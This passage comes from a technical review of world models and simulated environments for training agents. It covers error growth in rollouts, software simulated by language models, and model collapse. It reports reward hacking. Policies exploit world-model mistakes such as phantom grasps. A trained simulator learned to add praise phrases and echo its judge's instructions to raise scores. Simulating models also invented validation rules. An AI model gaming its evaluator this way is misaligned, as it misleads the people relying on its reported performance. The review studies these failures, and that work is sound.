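World models can also predict familiar motion fairly well in settings that weren't paired with it in training. ReSim learned dangerous swerves in a simulator and could generate them on realistic streets. Similarly, Hafner and colleagues' world model could apply what it had learned about Minecraft's controls to the Nether and the End. Both models had trained on the motion and the setting separately and had to combine them.

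Video models invent outcomes most often when objects make contact. Generators with extensive pretraining produced both the phantom grasps that Zhao and colleagues found and ReSim's car crossing the parapet. Internet video contains plenty of collisions, but it rarely shows different actions taken from the same moment. The version of ReSim trained without simulator clips helps test whether pretraining can make up for this. Both versions started from the same pretrained generator and trained on the same four million web clips, but people clearly preferred the one also trained on simulator clips of deliberate bad driving.

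Even a pretrained model has to guess at properties that the opening frames don't show, such as friction or the thickness of a liquid. A developer can supply the missing value or give the model more frames of the object moving before it starts to predict.

A modest amount of executed experience may help a lot with unusual actions. Fifty trajectories per task were enough to make a clear difference in simple simulators, and about 44,000 clips of bad driving were a tiny part of ReSim's data. But such clips also pass any mistakes in the simulator's physics on to the model.

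## Do small prediction errors grow, and do policies exploit them?

A world model that predicts single steps well can still produce a bad trajectory, because in an imagined rollout it predicts each step from its own previous prediction. If it places a cup one centimeter too far to the left, its later predictions start from a cup in the wrong place. Whether that centimeter matters ten steps later depends on the task.

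### How fast errors can grow

A short derivation puts a limit on the error. Suppose the model's prediction of the next situation is off by at most e when it starts from a correct one. Suppose also that when the model predicts the result of the same action from two situations a distance d apart, its predictions are at most L × d apart. L is the model's sensitivity, or Lipschitz constant.

Let Eₜ be the error after t steps. The next prediction starts from a situation that is off by Eₜ, which contributes an error of at most L × Eₜ. Even from the correct situation, the model could have been off by e. Therefore:

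Eₜ₊₁ ≤ L × Eₜ + e

The rollout starts from a real situation, so E₁ ≤ e, E₂ ≤ e + Le, and E₃ ≤ e + Le + L²e. After H steps:

E_H ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e(Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the limit is eH. The table uses e = 0.01, which could be one centimeter expressed in meters.

| Sensitivity L | Limit after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.099 |
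| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

With L = 0.9, each step shrinks the old error by at least a tenth and adds at most 0.01 meters of new error, so the total never exceeds 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 meters, however long the rollout. With L = 1.1, the upper bound on the total error exceeds 11 meters within 50 steps. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) finds that a model's sensitivity is central to its multi-step error.

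Contact makes L large. Suppose a gripper closes on the rim of a cup and lifts it 30 centimeters in one step, and a shift of two millimeters decides whether the grip holds. A two-millimeter error can then become a 30-centimeter error, so L is at least 150 for that step. Other branching events, such as a box tipping over or a warning window opening on a phone, also make L large. A drawer sliding shut shrinks errors, because it ends up closed wherever it started.

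The limit is often far above the actual error, and using one value of L for a whole rollout can make it useless. Suppose L is 0.9 for 49 steps and 10 for a single grasp. The error just before the grasp is below 0.1, so just afterward it is at most 10 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.01, and later steps shrink it. Using L = 10 for all 50 steps gives a limit of about 10⁴⁷. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. A policy that uses observations of the cup to correct its reach can reduce the sensitivity. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a limit on the error in total reward that depends on the combined sensitivity of the policy and the model.

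The limit can also be too low if developers estimate e from recorded behavior, because one-step errors tend to be larger in situations with little recorded data.

In one recent video model, measured prediction error grew slowly. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, built a world model on the video generator Wan2.2 and compared its output with 200 held-out recordings from the LIBERO simulated robot benchmark. On a scale of visual difference where 0 means identical, the model scored 0.047 over 128 frames and 0.091 over 512, so the error less than doubled when the rollouts were four times as long. But much of each frame is static background, so a score for the whole picture can stay low despite a small, decisive mistake such as a missed grasp.

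Part of that stability comes from two design choices. The model always receives the first real frame along with its own recent output. During training, the team added a little noise to the recent frames, which taught the model to cope with imperfect ones. In a smaller test, removing the first frame raised the 512-frame score from 0.091 to 0.133, and removing the noise raised it to 0.099.

### When training seeks out the errors

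This drift can happen with any sequence of actions. Training a policy in a world model adds another problem, model exploitation. Training searches for actions the model predicts will go well, and some of those look good only because the model is wrong.

Suppose a planner can choose among 1,000 plans. A model correctly predicts that five will succeed and 985 will fail, but wrongly predicts success for the other ten. A plan chosen at random has only a 1% chance of being misjudged, but a planner that picks at random from the 15 predicted successes has a two-thirds chance of choosing one that fails. Searching more thoroughly doesn't help, because the model rates the false successes as highly as the real ones. The uncertainty penalties used in offline reinforcement learning are meant to prevent this, but they work only if the model is uncertain about those ten plans.

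Exploitation can occur in a single step, so keeping rollouts short does not rule it out. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) reports a clear case. Its planner, RP1, is a small network that revises a plan eight times, using a world model's prediction of where the plan leads. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it to a target. In the failures that occurred when RP1 planned with a world model called LeWM, the gripper missed the cube, but LeWM had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway.

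Each plan covered only 25 small movements, which the world model predicted in five steps. The planner also had to keep its actions within 2.5 standard deviations of the demonstrated ones. Neither limit stopped it from finding the error. The original recordings came from an expert and probably contained few missed grasps, so a sequence of ordinary movements could still end in a situation that was rare in the model's training data.

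Jiang and colleagues observed a related pattern during training. In their system, WoVR, a robot policy practices by trial and error inside a video model, and a separate classifier judges success from the predicted frames. The policy's success rate inside the video model could keep rising while its success rate in the benchmark's own simulator lagged behind. Ordinary prediction errors could explain a constant gap, but a gap that grows during training suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the errors or is moving into situations the model predicts poorly.

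### Shorter rollouts and larger steps

One remedy is to reduce H, the number of predictions in a row. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced MBPO, a method that starts short imagined rollouts from real situations:

1. It picks a situation at random from the agent's past experience.
2. The current policy acts in the world model for k steps from there.
3. The policy trains on those imagined steps along with real ones.

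The paper measures model error as a difference in probability instead of a distance. Suppose the model's prediction has at most a 2% chance of departing from reality at each step. The chance that a rollout has gone wrong by step k is then at most 2% × k, or 20% after ten steps. This limit grows linearly and remains useful for contact, where a tiny shift can change the outcome and L is very large.

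Setting k to zero would remove model error, but the policy would then learn only from experience gathered by its older versions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the error from this mismatch between old and current policies shrinks as k grows, while model error grows in proportion to k. In an invented example where the mismatch error is 0.8ᵏ and the model error is 0.05k, the total is 1 at k = 0, falls to 0.56 at k = 7, and is back above 1 at k = 20. If the model error is 0.25k instead, the total is lowest at k = 0. The best rollout length can also vary from state to state, so *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

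WoVR applies the same idea to video. It starts some imagined rollouts from real frames recorded shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail, so the video model doesn't have to generate everything that leads up to it. On two sets of simulated tasks, the success rate averaged 82.5% with these starting points and 79.7% without them.

Short rollouts have a drawback when the reward comes late. If a task takes 200 steps and the rollout stops after five, another network has to estimate the reward from the remaining 195 steps, and that estimate can be wrong too.

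The need for real starting situations is a more serious problem for behavior nobody has demonstrated. WoVR could start its generated trajectories near the moment of failure because the robot had already attempted the tasks. A robot that has never poured can't supply a real frame of a half-tilted jug, so the model also has to generate the motion leading up to that point.

A developer can also reduce H by having the model predict several steps at once. RP1's world models predict the combined effect of five movements, and WoVR generates its video several frames at a time. With L = 1.1 and e = 0.01, five single-step predictions can accumulate an error of up to 0.061. If a model that predicts all five steps together is off by at most 0.03, the limit on the error after 50 steps falls from 11.6 to 5.7. The limit still grows exponentially, because each five-step block can multiply the existing error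 by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6.

Larger steps also make prediction harder. There are far more possible sequences of five actions than single actions, so the same recordings cover a smaller share of them. Neither team compared different block lengths, so their results don't show how much larger steps help.

### Retraining the model on the policy's own attempts

Running a policy outside the world model exposes any error in the model that the policy exploits. Sommer and Schilling ran RP1 in the simulator for 3,600 episodes, mixed the results equally with the original expert data, and fine-tuned the world model on the mixture. They then retrained the planner in the corrected model and repeated the process once.

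With a second world model, PLDM, success rose from 85.3% to 93.3% after two rounds. Doing nothing scored 56% on these tasks, so the team also reported the share of the remaining 44 points that each planner gained. That share rose from 66.6% to 84.8%. With LeWM, success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% after one round and did not improve after the second.

The team reports that false grasps became much less common in LeWM, but gives no count. Planning improved more with PLDM, and the team doesn't describe false grasps in that model. It is therefore plausible that fixing false grasps improved planning, but the team didn't measure this. The extra episodes might also have helped just by giving the model more data.

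WoVR tested that explanation by holding the amount of data constant. It trained versions of the world model on different sets of trajectories and let the policy practice in each version. The table gives the policy's average success rate on the same two sets of tasks, which was 50% before any practice.

| Trajectories used to train the world model | Success after practice |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
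| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 trajectories of the old behavior added 1.7 points, while 1,000 of the new behavior added 6.7. This is good evidence that a world model needs data from the policy being trained in it, not just more data. After the update, success inside the video model also matched success in the simulator more closely.

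The gains carried over to real robots. Across three tasks on a precise arm, with 30 trials each, practice in WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0%. On a less precise arm with three other tasks, it raised success from 15.5% to 28.9%. WMPO, an earlier system that treats its video model as an ordinary simulator, reached 64.5% on the first arm and 18.9% on the second. On LIBERO's longest tasks, WMPO left success unchanged at 13.8%, while WoVR raised it to 35.8%. That fits the idea that errors do more harm over long rollouts, although WoVR also used a larger video generator.

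In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a robot policy in a video world model that starts from a single image, and a model that interprets images and text judges whether the policy succeeded. They collected about 100 trajectories from a real robot for each of four tasks, including successes and failures, and fine-tuned the video model on them. After more training in the updated model, the policy closed a drawer 95% of the time, up from 62%.

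It's unclear how much of that improvement came from correcting the world model. In a separate test, the team let the original policy practice in the original world model, starting from an image of the drawer it had to close. Success on that task rose from 62% to 100% with no new robot data, although performance on other tasks generally got worse. Practice on the test scene may therefore explain much of the gain to 95%.

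Retraining requires letting the policy fail in the real environment, which imagined data was partly meant to avoid. RP1's 3,600 episodes per round were easy to collect in a simulator, but at a minute each they would take 60 hours on one robot. The new policy can also exploit new errors. Sommer and Schilling say that retraining reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and that when it recurs remains an open question.

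### Filtering imagined trajectories

A developer can discard the model's bad output instead of correcting the model. But keeping only the imagined trajectories that appear to succeed still selects for predicted success. In the example with 1,000 plans, a filter based on the model's predicted outcomes would keep all 15 apparent successes, including the ten false ones.

Sharma and colleagues tried a filter of this kind. They ran the original policy in the world model, used another model to select the successes, and trained the policy to imitate both these and real demonstrations. On the real robot, success at putting an eggplant in a sink rose from 4% to 10%, and success at putting it in a basket rose from 8% to 17%. Success at opening a drawer fell from 40% to 30%, and success at closing it barely changed. The standard errors of these figures range from 3 to 17 points, so none of the four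 differences is clearly more than chance.

Trial and error in the same world model raised success rates on the two eggplant tasks to 72% and 78%. The team suggests that imitation is more vulnerable to hallucinations and mistaken judgments of success because it copies every trajectory the judge accepts. In addition, all the imitated trajectories came from the original policy, while trial and error produced new ones as the policy improved. The team still warns that policies may exploit hallucinated physics, and recommends rigorous safety checks before anyone relies on these policies in safety-critical settings.

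Drift affects imagined software as well. Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine to Act*, trained an image-editing model to turn one phone screenshot into the next. A language model invents a task and describes the screens it would involve, and the image model draws them one after another. The team describes the growth of errors with a formula that, simplified, is:

next error ≈ A × (current image error) + B × (error in the description) + drawing error

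A plays the same role as L, and the other two terms are the new error at each step. For example, if the description doesn't mention that the keyboard should close, the image model may leave it on the screen. Blurred text from one step can look like a real feature of the app in the next. The team didn't measure A or B, but another model's ratings of the screenshots fell from 70.7 out of 100 after one step to 64.2 after five and 48.8 after ten. The ratings are noisy, since those for one rival image model's screenshots rose from 34.0 to 49.0 between the first and fifth steps.

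The filter is a model that is given each generated screenshot and attempts the intended action. It outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the team rejects screenshots that score below 90. About 85% of screenshots passed at step one and 80% at step ten. Among trajectories that reached ten steps, only 9.3% passed at every step.

Ning and colleagues attribute these losses to compounding errors, but most ten-step trajectories would fail somewhere even if each screenshot's errors were independent, because the ten pass rates multiply to about 13%. The nearly constant pass rate also suggests that the filter misses much of the drift. The filter checks whether a screen supports the next action, such as by having the right button, so a screen can pass and still differ from what the app would have shown.

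The team didn't train an agent on unfiltered trajectories, so the filter's effect on training is unknown. Adding filtered, imagined trajectories to real ones gave a small benefit, raising an agent's success rate from 42.7% to 44.8% on a benchmark of tasks in working Android apps. Adding real screenshots with new colors and icons instead raised it to 47.4%, and that method doesn't require predicting what an action does.

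Using both kinds of generated data with the real trajectories gave the best overall result, 48.3%, but success on the hardest tasks fell from 13.2% to 10.5%. The team suspects that errors in long imagined trajectories caused the drop. That group has only 19 tasks, so the drop amounts to about half a task, which is too little to confirm their explanation.

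## Can a language model stand in for the software an agent acts on?

The phone screens that Ning and colleagues generated were pictures, but much of the software that agents use replies in text. A language model can imitate that software directly. The agent sends a command or tool call, a second language model writes the reply that a website, terminal or database might have given, and the agent chooses its next action from that reply. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the simulator's task with a formula that, simplified, is:

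ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

Here c is a description of the software, the o terms are its replies so far, the a terms are the agent's actions, and ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted next reply. The simulator is a world model that works in text.

Simulating software with a language model is attractive because no airline would let an untrained agent practice canceling bookings in its live system, and building a working copy takes engineering that developers must repeat for each new system.

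Standing in for software is difficult because the software's replies don't show everything that happens. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file called report.txt. A terminal may print nothing useful in response, but if the agent tries to open the file many turns later, it should get an error. Real software has stored the deletion, while a language model usually has to work out from the transcript alone that the file is gone.

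### Practice without the software

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) tried using general-purpose models in place of the software an agent acts on. Their system, Simia, produces training data in two ways.

In Simia, a language model writes trajectories, including the software's replies. Its prompt contains the available tools, the rules the agent must follow and one example trajectory. The team used GPT-5 and o4-mini to generate 90,000 new trajectories from about 5,000 examples of airline and retail customer service. Simia discards trajectories that call nonexistent tools, but it doesn't check whether the software's replies are right.

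The team then tested the trained agents on τ²-Bench, where working code executes the tool calls. Qwen2.5-32B's average success rate rose from 36.9% to 58.9%, above GPT-4o's 54.2%. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 23.8% to 49.3%, compared with 35.7% when trained only on the original examples. Another small model did at least as well when trained on 5,000 generated trajectories as on the 5,000 originals, so quantity alone doesn't explain why the generated data were useful.

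These results don't show that the invented replies were accurate. Each trajectory also contains decisions by GPT-5 or o4-mini, which are both much better at these tasks than the models trained to imitate them. A policy can learn a good decision from a transcript even if the customer's address in it is made up.

Simia's other method generates the software's replies one turn at a time, so the policy can learn by trial and error. The team had o4-mini simulate a set of office programs while Qwen2.5-7B practiced tasks that each used one program. They then tested the trained model in the real benchmark, on tasks that required two or three programs.

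| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Generated trajectories only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Plus practice in the real office software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Plus practice in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Surprisingly, the agent did better after practicing in the simulator than in the real software. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator's error messages were more helpful. When the agent tried to schedule a conflicting event, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while the simulator's message included the reason, an overlap with a lunch break. Such hints could plausibly help an agent learn even though the real software doesn't give them, much as a teacher's explanations help a student.

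The lead is small, though. If the test sets have 51 and 55 tasks, which fits nearly all the scores the team reports on this benchmark, the simulator leads by about two tasks in one group and three in the other. The simulator also had help, because the team's prompt for the office simulator includes the test data for each task, even though the team describes simulation without access to the software's data. During practice, o4-mini both simulated the software and judged whether each attempt had succeeded, which is the least independent arrangement in the earlier ranking of verifiers.

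### A simulator trained on real replies

The Qwen team trained a simulator specifically for the job. They used more than ten million recorded interactions with seven kinds of software, including terminals, search engines and Android phones. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to continue the recorded interactions. It also trained on text about fields such as law and medicine, because imitating a hospital's information system requires medical knowledge.
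2. It learned to reason about what an action would do before writing the reply, from 7,094 selected examples.
3. It practiced by reinforcement learning. A language model scored each predicted reply for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. For some of the data, a program also checked the reply. The team weighted the judge and the program at nine to one.

During the third stage, the simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its replies and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the replies more accurate. The world model was exploiting its judge, just as a policy can exploit a world model's mistakes.

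The team made three changes in response. Where only one reply could be correct, such as the contents of a file, the judge had to look for an exact match, so praise earned no reward. The team also hid the simulator's reasoning from the judge. The program's checks helped too, because wording can't influence them.

Another judge compared predicted replies with the real ones on 2,170 recorded interactions from sources outside the training data. The larger of two trained simulators scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 before this training. GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 58.3. All the models did worst at imitating search engines, where the top score was 37.8. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities.

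The more important test is whether agents that practice in the simulator do better elsewhere. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that sort email, schedule events and manage files. The simulator had never trained on OpenClaw. The team used a small set of real OpenClaw recordings to generate 4,000 practice environments with different files, accounts and requests. Practice raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When the general model Qwen3.6-Plus was the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, almost the same as without practice.

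That is good evidence that the simulator's quality matters. It is weaker evidence for the three-stage training, because Qwen3.6-Plus was not the model the team started from. The starting model predicted replies better than Qwen3.6-Plus (54.7 against 50.8), and the team didn't report using it as a simulator for this practice.

Even the specialized simulator didn't always help. On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 applications, an agent scored 32.4% before practice and 31.5% afterward. On the 127 tasks of MCPMark, its score rose from 21.5% to 24.6%, or about four tasks. The team then gave the simulator detailed instructions for each practice task, and the scores reached 36.1% on Tool Decathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark.

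Those instructions described the hidden state of the software, such as the contents of its database and who had permission to do what. They also made practice harder by having the simulator return errors, withhold results or split them over several pages. The team attributes the earlier failure to a simulator without enough grounding to reply faithfully. That fits the first change, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. The descriptions came from tasks that stronger agents had completed in real software, so the version that worked also contained more evidence about how that software behaves.

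### Searching an invented world

Since factual accuracy is the simulator's weakest point, the Qwen team also had an agent search 1,000 fictional worlds, where the simulator doesn't need true facts. In one, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the simulator writes news articles and population records consistent with that.

Each world has a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. A program queries the database to find an answer, and a language model then writes a question to fit that answer. During practice, the agent searches for the answer and the simulator writes the search results and web pages. The simulator is told to put only part of the information in the search results, so that the agent has to open pages and combine what it finds.

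The team tested the agents on WideSearch, which has 200 tasks that require filling in a table with facts from the real web. Its main score combines the share of an agent's entries that are right with the share of the required entries it finds. After training in fictional worlds, a smaller agent improved from 34.0 to 50.3 and a larger one from 70.1 to 74.0.

The smaller agent reached 45.6 after practicing with a live search engine. That comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, so live practice might have caught up later. The fictional worlds seem to have done better at least partly because they gave harder practice. Both agents learned to search less often, but the one trained on fiction went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the one trained on the live engine dropped to 1.5. Real search results often contained enough to answer the practice questions, so the second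 agent had little reason to open pages. A developer could also make practice with a real search engine harder by hiding parts of its results.

Invented facts may be safer than imitations of real ones. An agent can't answer a question about a fictional Mars colony from memory, so it has to learn to search. It is also less likely to form false beliefs about the real world. If a simulator imitates a real search engine and gets a medicine's dose wrong, the agent may learn the wrong dose. A false figure for the population of Mars in 2030 does less damage because it doesn't replace a true one.

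The second reason is still only an argument, since the WideSearch score doesn't measure whether an agent has picked up false beliefs. The fictional worlds also aren't fully separate from reality. Some give real phone brands nonexistent models and future market rankings, which an agent could in principle remember as claims about real companies.

Using fictional content also solves only part of the problem. A developer can invent a file's contents, but deleting the file must have the same effect as it would in reality. If the simulator makes up a different rule for deletion, the agent learns something false about real terminals.

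### Correct replies, wrong records

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict the effects of tool calls. The team collected 400 calls from 167 small programs, such as one that verifies login codes and one that manages investment funds. For each call, a model received all the program's stored data and the tool's source code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the data. The team compared each prediction with what had happened when the code ran.

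The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They predicted the stored data correctly 99% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when a call changed the data. The table shows the range across models for the original cases and for a later set with 100 cases in each row.

| Changes to the stored data | Original set | Larger set |
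|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |

Difficulty depends on more than the number of changes. Several models did better with seven changes than with five or six, often because the call repeated one simple change, such as marking consecutive dates as unavailable.

Many of these errors would be invisible to an agent. For four of the models, the reply was exactly right in 50% to 64% of the failed updates with three or more changes. In one case, a call to verify a login code had to change five values. Six of the seven models gave the correct reply, but none updated all five values correctly. The agent would read that the login had succeeded, and the error would become visible only if a later action depended on one of the wrong values.

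Models also made up rules. Given three valid wildlife sightings to record, three models rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, such as 38.75. A fourth rejected them as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. The source code the models were given contained no rule for rejecting the sightings, so these errors came from the models' expectations about such software.

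The scoring counts a whole update as wrong if any value in it is wrong. Some values depend on the clock when the code runs, so no model could predict them exactly. For the six models they analyzed this way, Liu and colleagues found such values in 23% to 28% of the failures on updates with three or more changes. Even if all those failures counted as successes, the six models would have been right on only about 30% to 42% of these updates.

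Some groups in the original test were also very small, with as few as four cases at some of the highest numbers of changes. The larger set mostly fixes this and shows the same steep decline.

The models in the main test answered without reasoning first. With reasoning turned on, they were right in 19.0% to 24.7% of the cases where data changed. The weakest model improved from 10% to 19%, but the others improved by less than three points, if at all. Today's strongest models are newer than these seven and may do better.

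Specialized training helped mainly with simple updates. The team trained a small model on 6,230 examples from other programs. Its overall accuracy was 45.3%, slightly higher than the 42.3% achieved by the best of the seven. On updates with five changes, it was right 2% of the time.

The test is in one way easier than the work of a simulator like Simia, which has to reconstruct the stored data from a transcript and build on any mistakes it has already made. If a model gets a one-change update right 81% of the time, and its errors are independent and never cancel out, the chance that its records are still correct after five such updates is 0.81⁵, or about 35%. For a model that gets 53% of updates right, the chance is about 4%.

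### How a flawed simulator can train a better agent

Simia and the Qwen team's simulator produced gains despite these error rates, partly because much of what a simulator writes doesn't have to be true. An agent needs to learn to look up a customer's booking before changing it, and that lesson is the same whether or not the customer exists. Similarly, the Qwen team's judge requires a file the agent wrote to have exactly the same contents when the agent opens it, but the version number of a program that was already installed only has to be plausible.

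EnvSimBench counts every wrong value, but only errors that change a later reply or the reward affect the agent. A login time that is off by a minute usually does no harm, but if a booking stays active after the agent cancels it, the agent may learn to cancel everything twice.

Trial and error can also tolerate some wrong rewards. Suppose a careful way of doing a task really succeeds 80% of the time and a careless way 40%. If the simulator reports the wrong outcome in a random fifth of attempts, the careful way appears to succeed 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and the careless way 44% (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). Training still favors the careful way, although it may take more attempts for the difference to show.

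Consistent errors are much worse. If the simulator always accepts a command that the real software rejects, more practice makes the agent more likely to use that command.

Long and colleagues tested a language model as a simulator for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent played 100 tasks in the real game and again in the simulator, where the language model wrote the replies. The agent succeeded 93% of the time in the real game and 97% in the simulator, but only 3% of the action sequences from the simulator worked when replayed in the real game. In one case, the agent tried to place a box of tissues with the command "put," which the game doesn't support. The simulator replied that the box was in place, and its later replies in that task repeated the mistake.

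Replay is a harsh test because the agent can't react to a failed command. In the real game, it would have seen the error and might have tried another. The team also didn't train an agent in the simulator, so the 3% shows what training there would have rewarded, not how a trained agent would behave. Still, a 97% success rate inside a simulator is very little evidence that the simulator is accurate.

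The gains that the Simia and Qwen teams report are more trustworthy because they come from tests outside the simulator, but they may not extend to every kind of software. *Agent-World* found that a simulator-trained model did well on τ²-Bench but poorly on two other tool-use benchmarks, although this result comes from the developers of a competing method. The practice for Tool Decathlon, which did not help, also suggests this limit.

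It isn't clear which simulator errors do the most damage. The Qwen team's comparison of two simulators suggests that overall quality matters, but it doesn't identify the mistakes that agents pick up. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of training environments, that researchers have done too little to evaluate how faithful these environments are.

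### Adding records and writing real code

Long and colleagues' own system, Trace2Env, is meant for cases where the original software is unavailable but recordings of its use remain. A language model first turns the recordings into a reference book of commands, rules and real examples. During practice, the simulator uses this book and keeps a separate record of the current situation. For each action the agent takes, the simulator proposes a reply and a list of changes to that record, and a program checks the changes against the known rules before saving them.

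With this system, the agent's success rate inside the simulated ALFWorld fell from 97% to 88%, but the share of its action sequences that worked in the real game rose from 3% to 85%. When the agent tried the wrong command, "put," the simulator correctly left the tissues in the agent's inventory, and the agent then found the right command. In SciWorld, a text game about science experiments, the share that worked in the real game rose from 45% to 60%, compared with 85% for an agent that played the real game.

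The reference book of recordings seems to help more than the system for tracking and checking changes, at least for predicting single replies. Across seven other environments, a plain simulator scored 69.5 out of 100. Adding only the tracking system raised that to 70.8, adding only the reference book raised it to 74.4, and adding both raised it to 75.9. The team didn't report the same breakdown for the two games, where keeping track of earlier actions should matter more.

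A more thorough solution is to have a language model write the software. The model writes the code for a booking system once, and a computer then runs it for every tool call, so a canceled booking stays canceled. The trajectories are then executed, even though the software is synthetic. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 such environments with working databases. If the generated code doesn't run, the language model receives the error message and tries to fix the code. More code compares the database before and after the agent's work, and a language model uses the comparison to help decide whether the agent succeeded.

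Code that runs reliably can still be a poor copy of the real product. A synthetic booking system may lack a refund rule that the airline's system has, and an agent that practices there will never learn the rule. *Agent-World* reports that agents trained by rival methods in several kinds of coded environments, including those from *Agent World Model*, were still weak on tasks involving GitHub and Notion. *Agent-World*'s own environments use data collected from the web to make them more realistic, but its smaller agent still scored only 8.9% on the MCPMark tasks, compared with 61.8% on τ²-Bench.

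The main limitation of coded software is that it can't easily produce open-ended text, such as the pages an agent might find on the web. The fictional search worlds suggest one way to combine the two methods. A database stores the facts and a program computes the answers, while a language model writes only the text the agent reads.

Developers can also use recordings without simulating anything, by training the agent itself to predict how real software will reply. The correct replies in this training come from real software, so the agent doesn't learn from invented ones. The Qwen team trained one model this way and then tested it as an agent, with no further practice. Its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, and its success rate on a set of terminal tasks rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. During those terminal tasks, its accuracy at predicting the results of its own commands also rose, from 69.9%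 to 78.3%.

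## Does training on generated data round after round degrade models?

An agent trained on generated trajectories can generate the next batch, and its successor can train on that. Errors can then build up across rounds, which is a different risk from errors growing within one rollout. A fault too small to matter in one round may become serious if every round passes it on and adds to it.

Researchers call this decline model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues define it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data. Models first lose rare cases, and later their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

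### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest example needs no neural network. Suppose the height at which people release a cup follows a bell curve, and someone repeats three steps:

1. Draw 100 samples from the current curve.
2. Fit a new bell curve to them, with their average as its center and their average squared distance from that center as its variance.
3. Discard the samples and continue with the new curve.

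The new variance tends to be slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true center. With n samples a round, the expected variance after t rounds is

E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ₀²

At 100 samples a round, it falls by 1% each time, to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds.

Rare values are lost at a far higher rate than common ones. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the center doesn't move, the share of values more than one original standard deviation from the center drops from 32% to 10%. The share more than three original standard deviations away drops from one in 370 to less than one in a million.

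Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, so the average variance over many runs stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in a single run still goes to zero with probability 1. For example, suppose the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half in each round. Its average never changes, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the starting value.

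Behaviors can disappear completely. Suppose 1% of a robot's trajectories show it recovering from a slipped grip, and its generator produces each behavior with the same probability as in its training data. The chance that the next 100 trajectories contain no recovery is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a behavior with a 10% share, the chance of it being absent is less than one in 30,000. Once a behavior is missing from the training data, this generator can never produce it again. This is a particular concern for recoveries, which are already rare in robot recordings such as DROID.

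Larger datasets slow the overall narrowing. For a dataset of n samples, the expected variance halves in about 0.69n rounds, which is 69 rounds for 100 samples and about 166,000 for the 240,000 trajectories that DreamGen's team generated for one benchmark. But a behavior that appears about once per dataset has roughly a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round, however large the dataset is. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) studies how to forecast such losses after one generation.

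Shumailov and colleagues identify two sources of error besides limited samples. First, the model may be too simple for the data. For example, if half of a group of drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a single bell curve fitted to their steering will center on the obstacle. Second, the training procedure may fail to find the best fit, even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

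The team also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. It generated continuations of passages from a standard text collection, and the next model trained on those continuations. When the team kept none of the original text, later models predicted real text noticeably worse. When they added back a random 10% of it in every round, the decline was minor, but they also trained those models for twice as long. The experiment probably exaggerates the loss of rare text because the models used beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation and discards unlikely text even if a model has learned its frequency perfectly.

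### Replacing data or keeping it

Both the bell-curve example and the harsher language-model test discard the original data after the first round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues studied what happens when developers instead add each new batch to all the data they already have.

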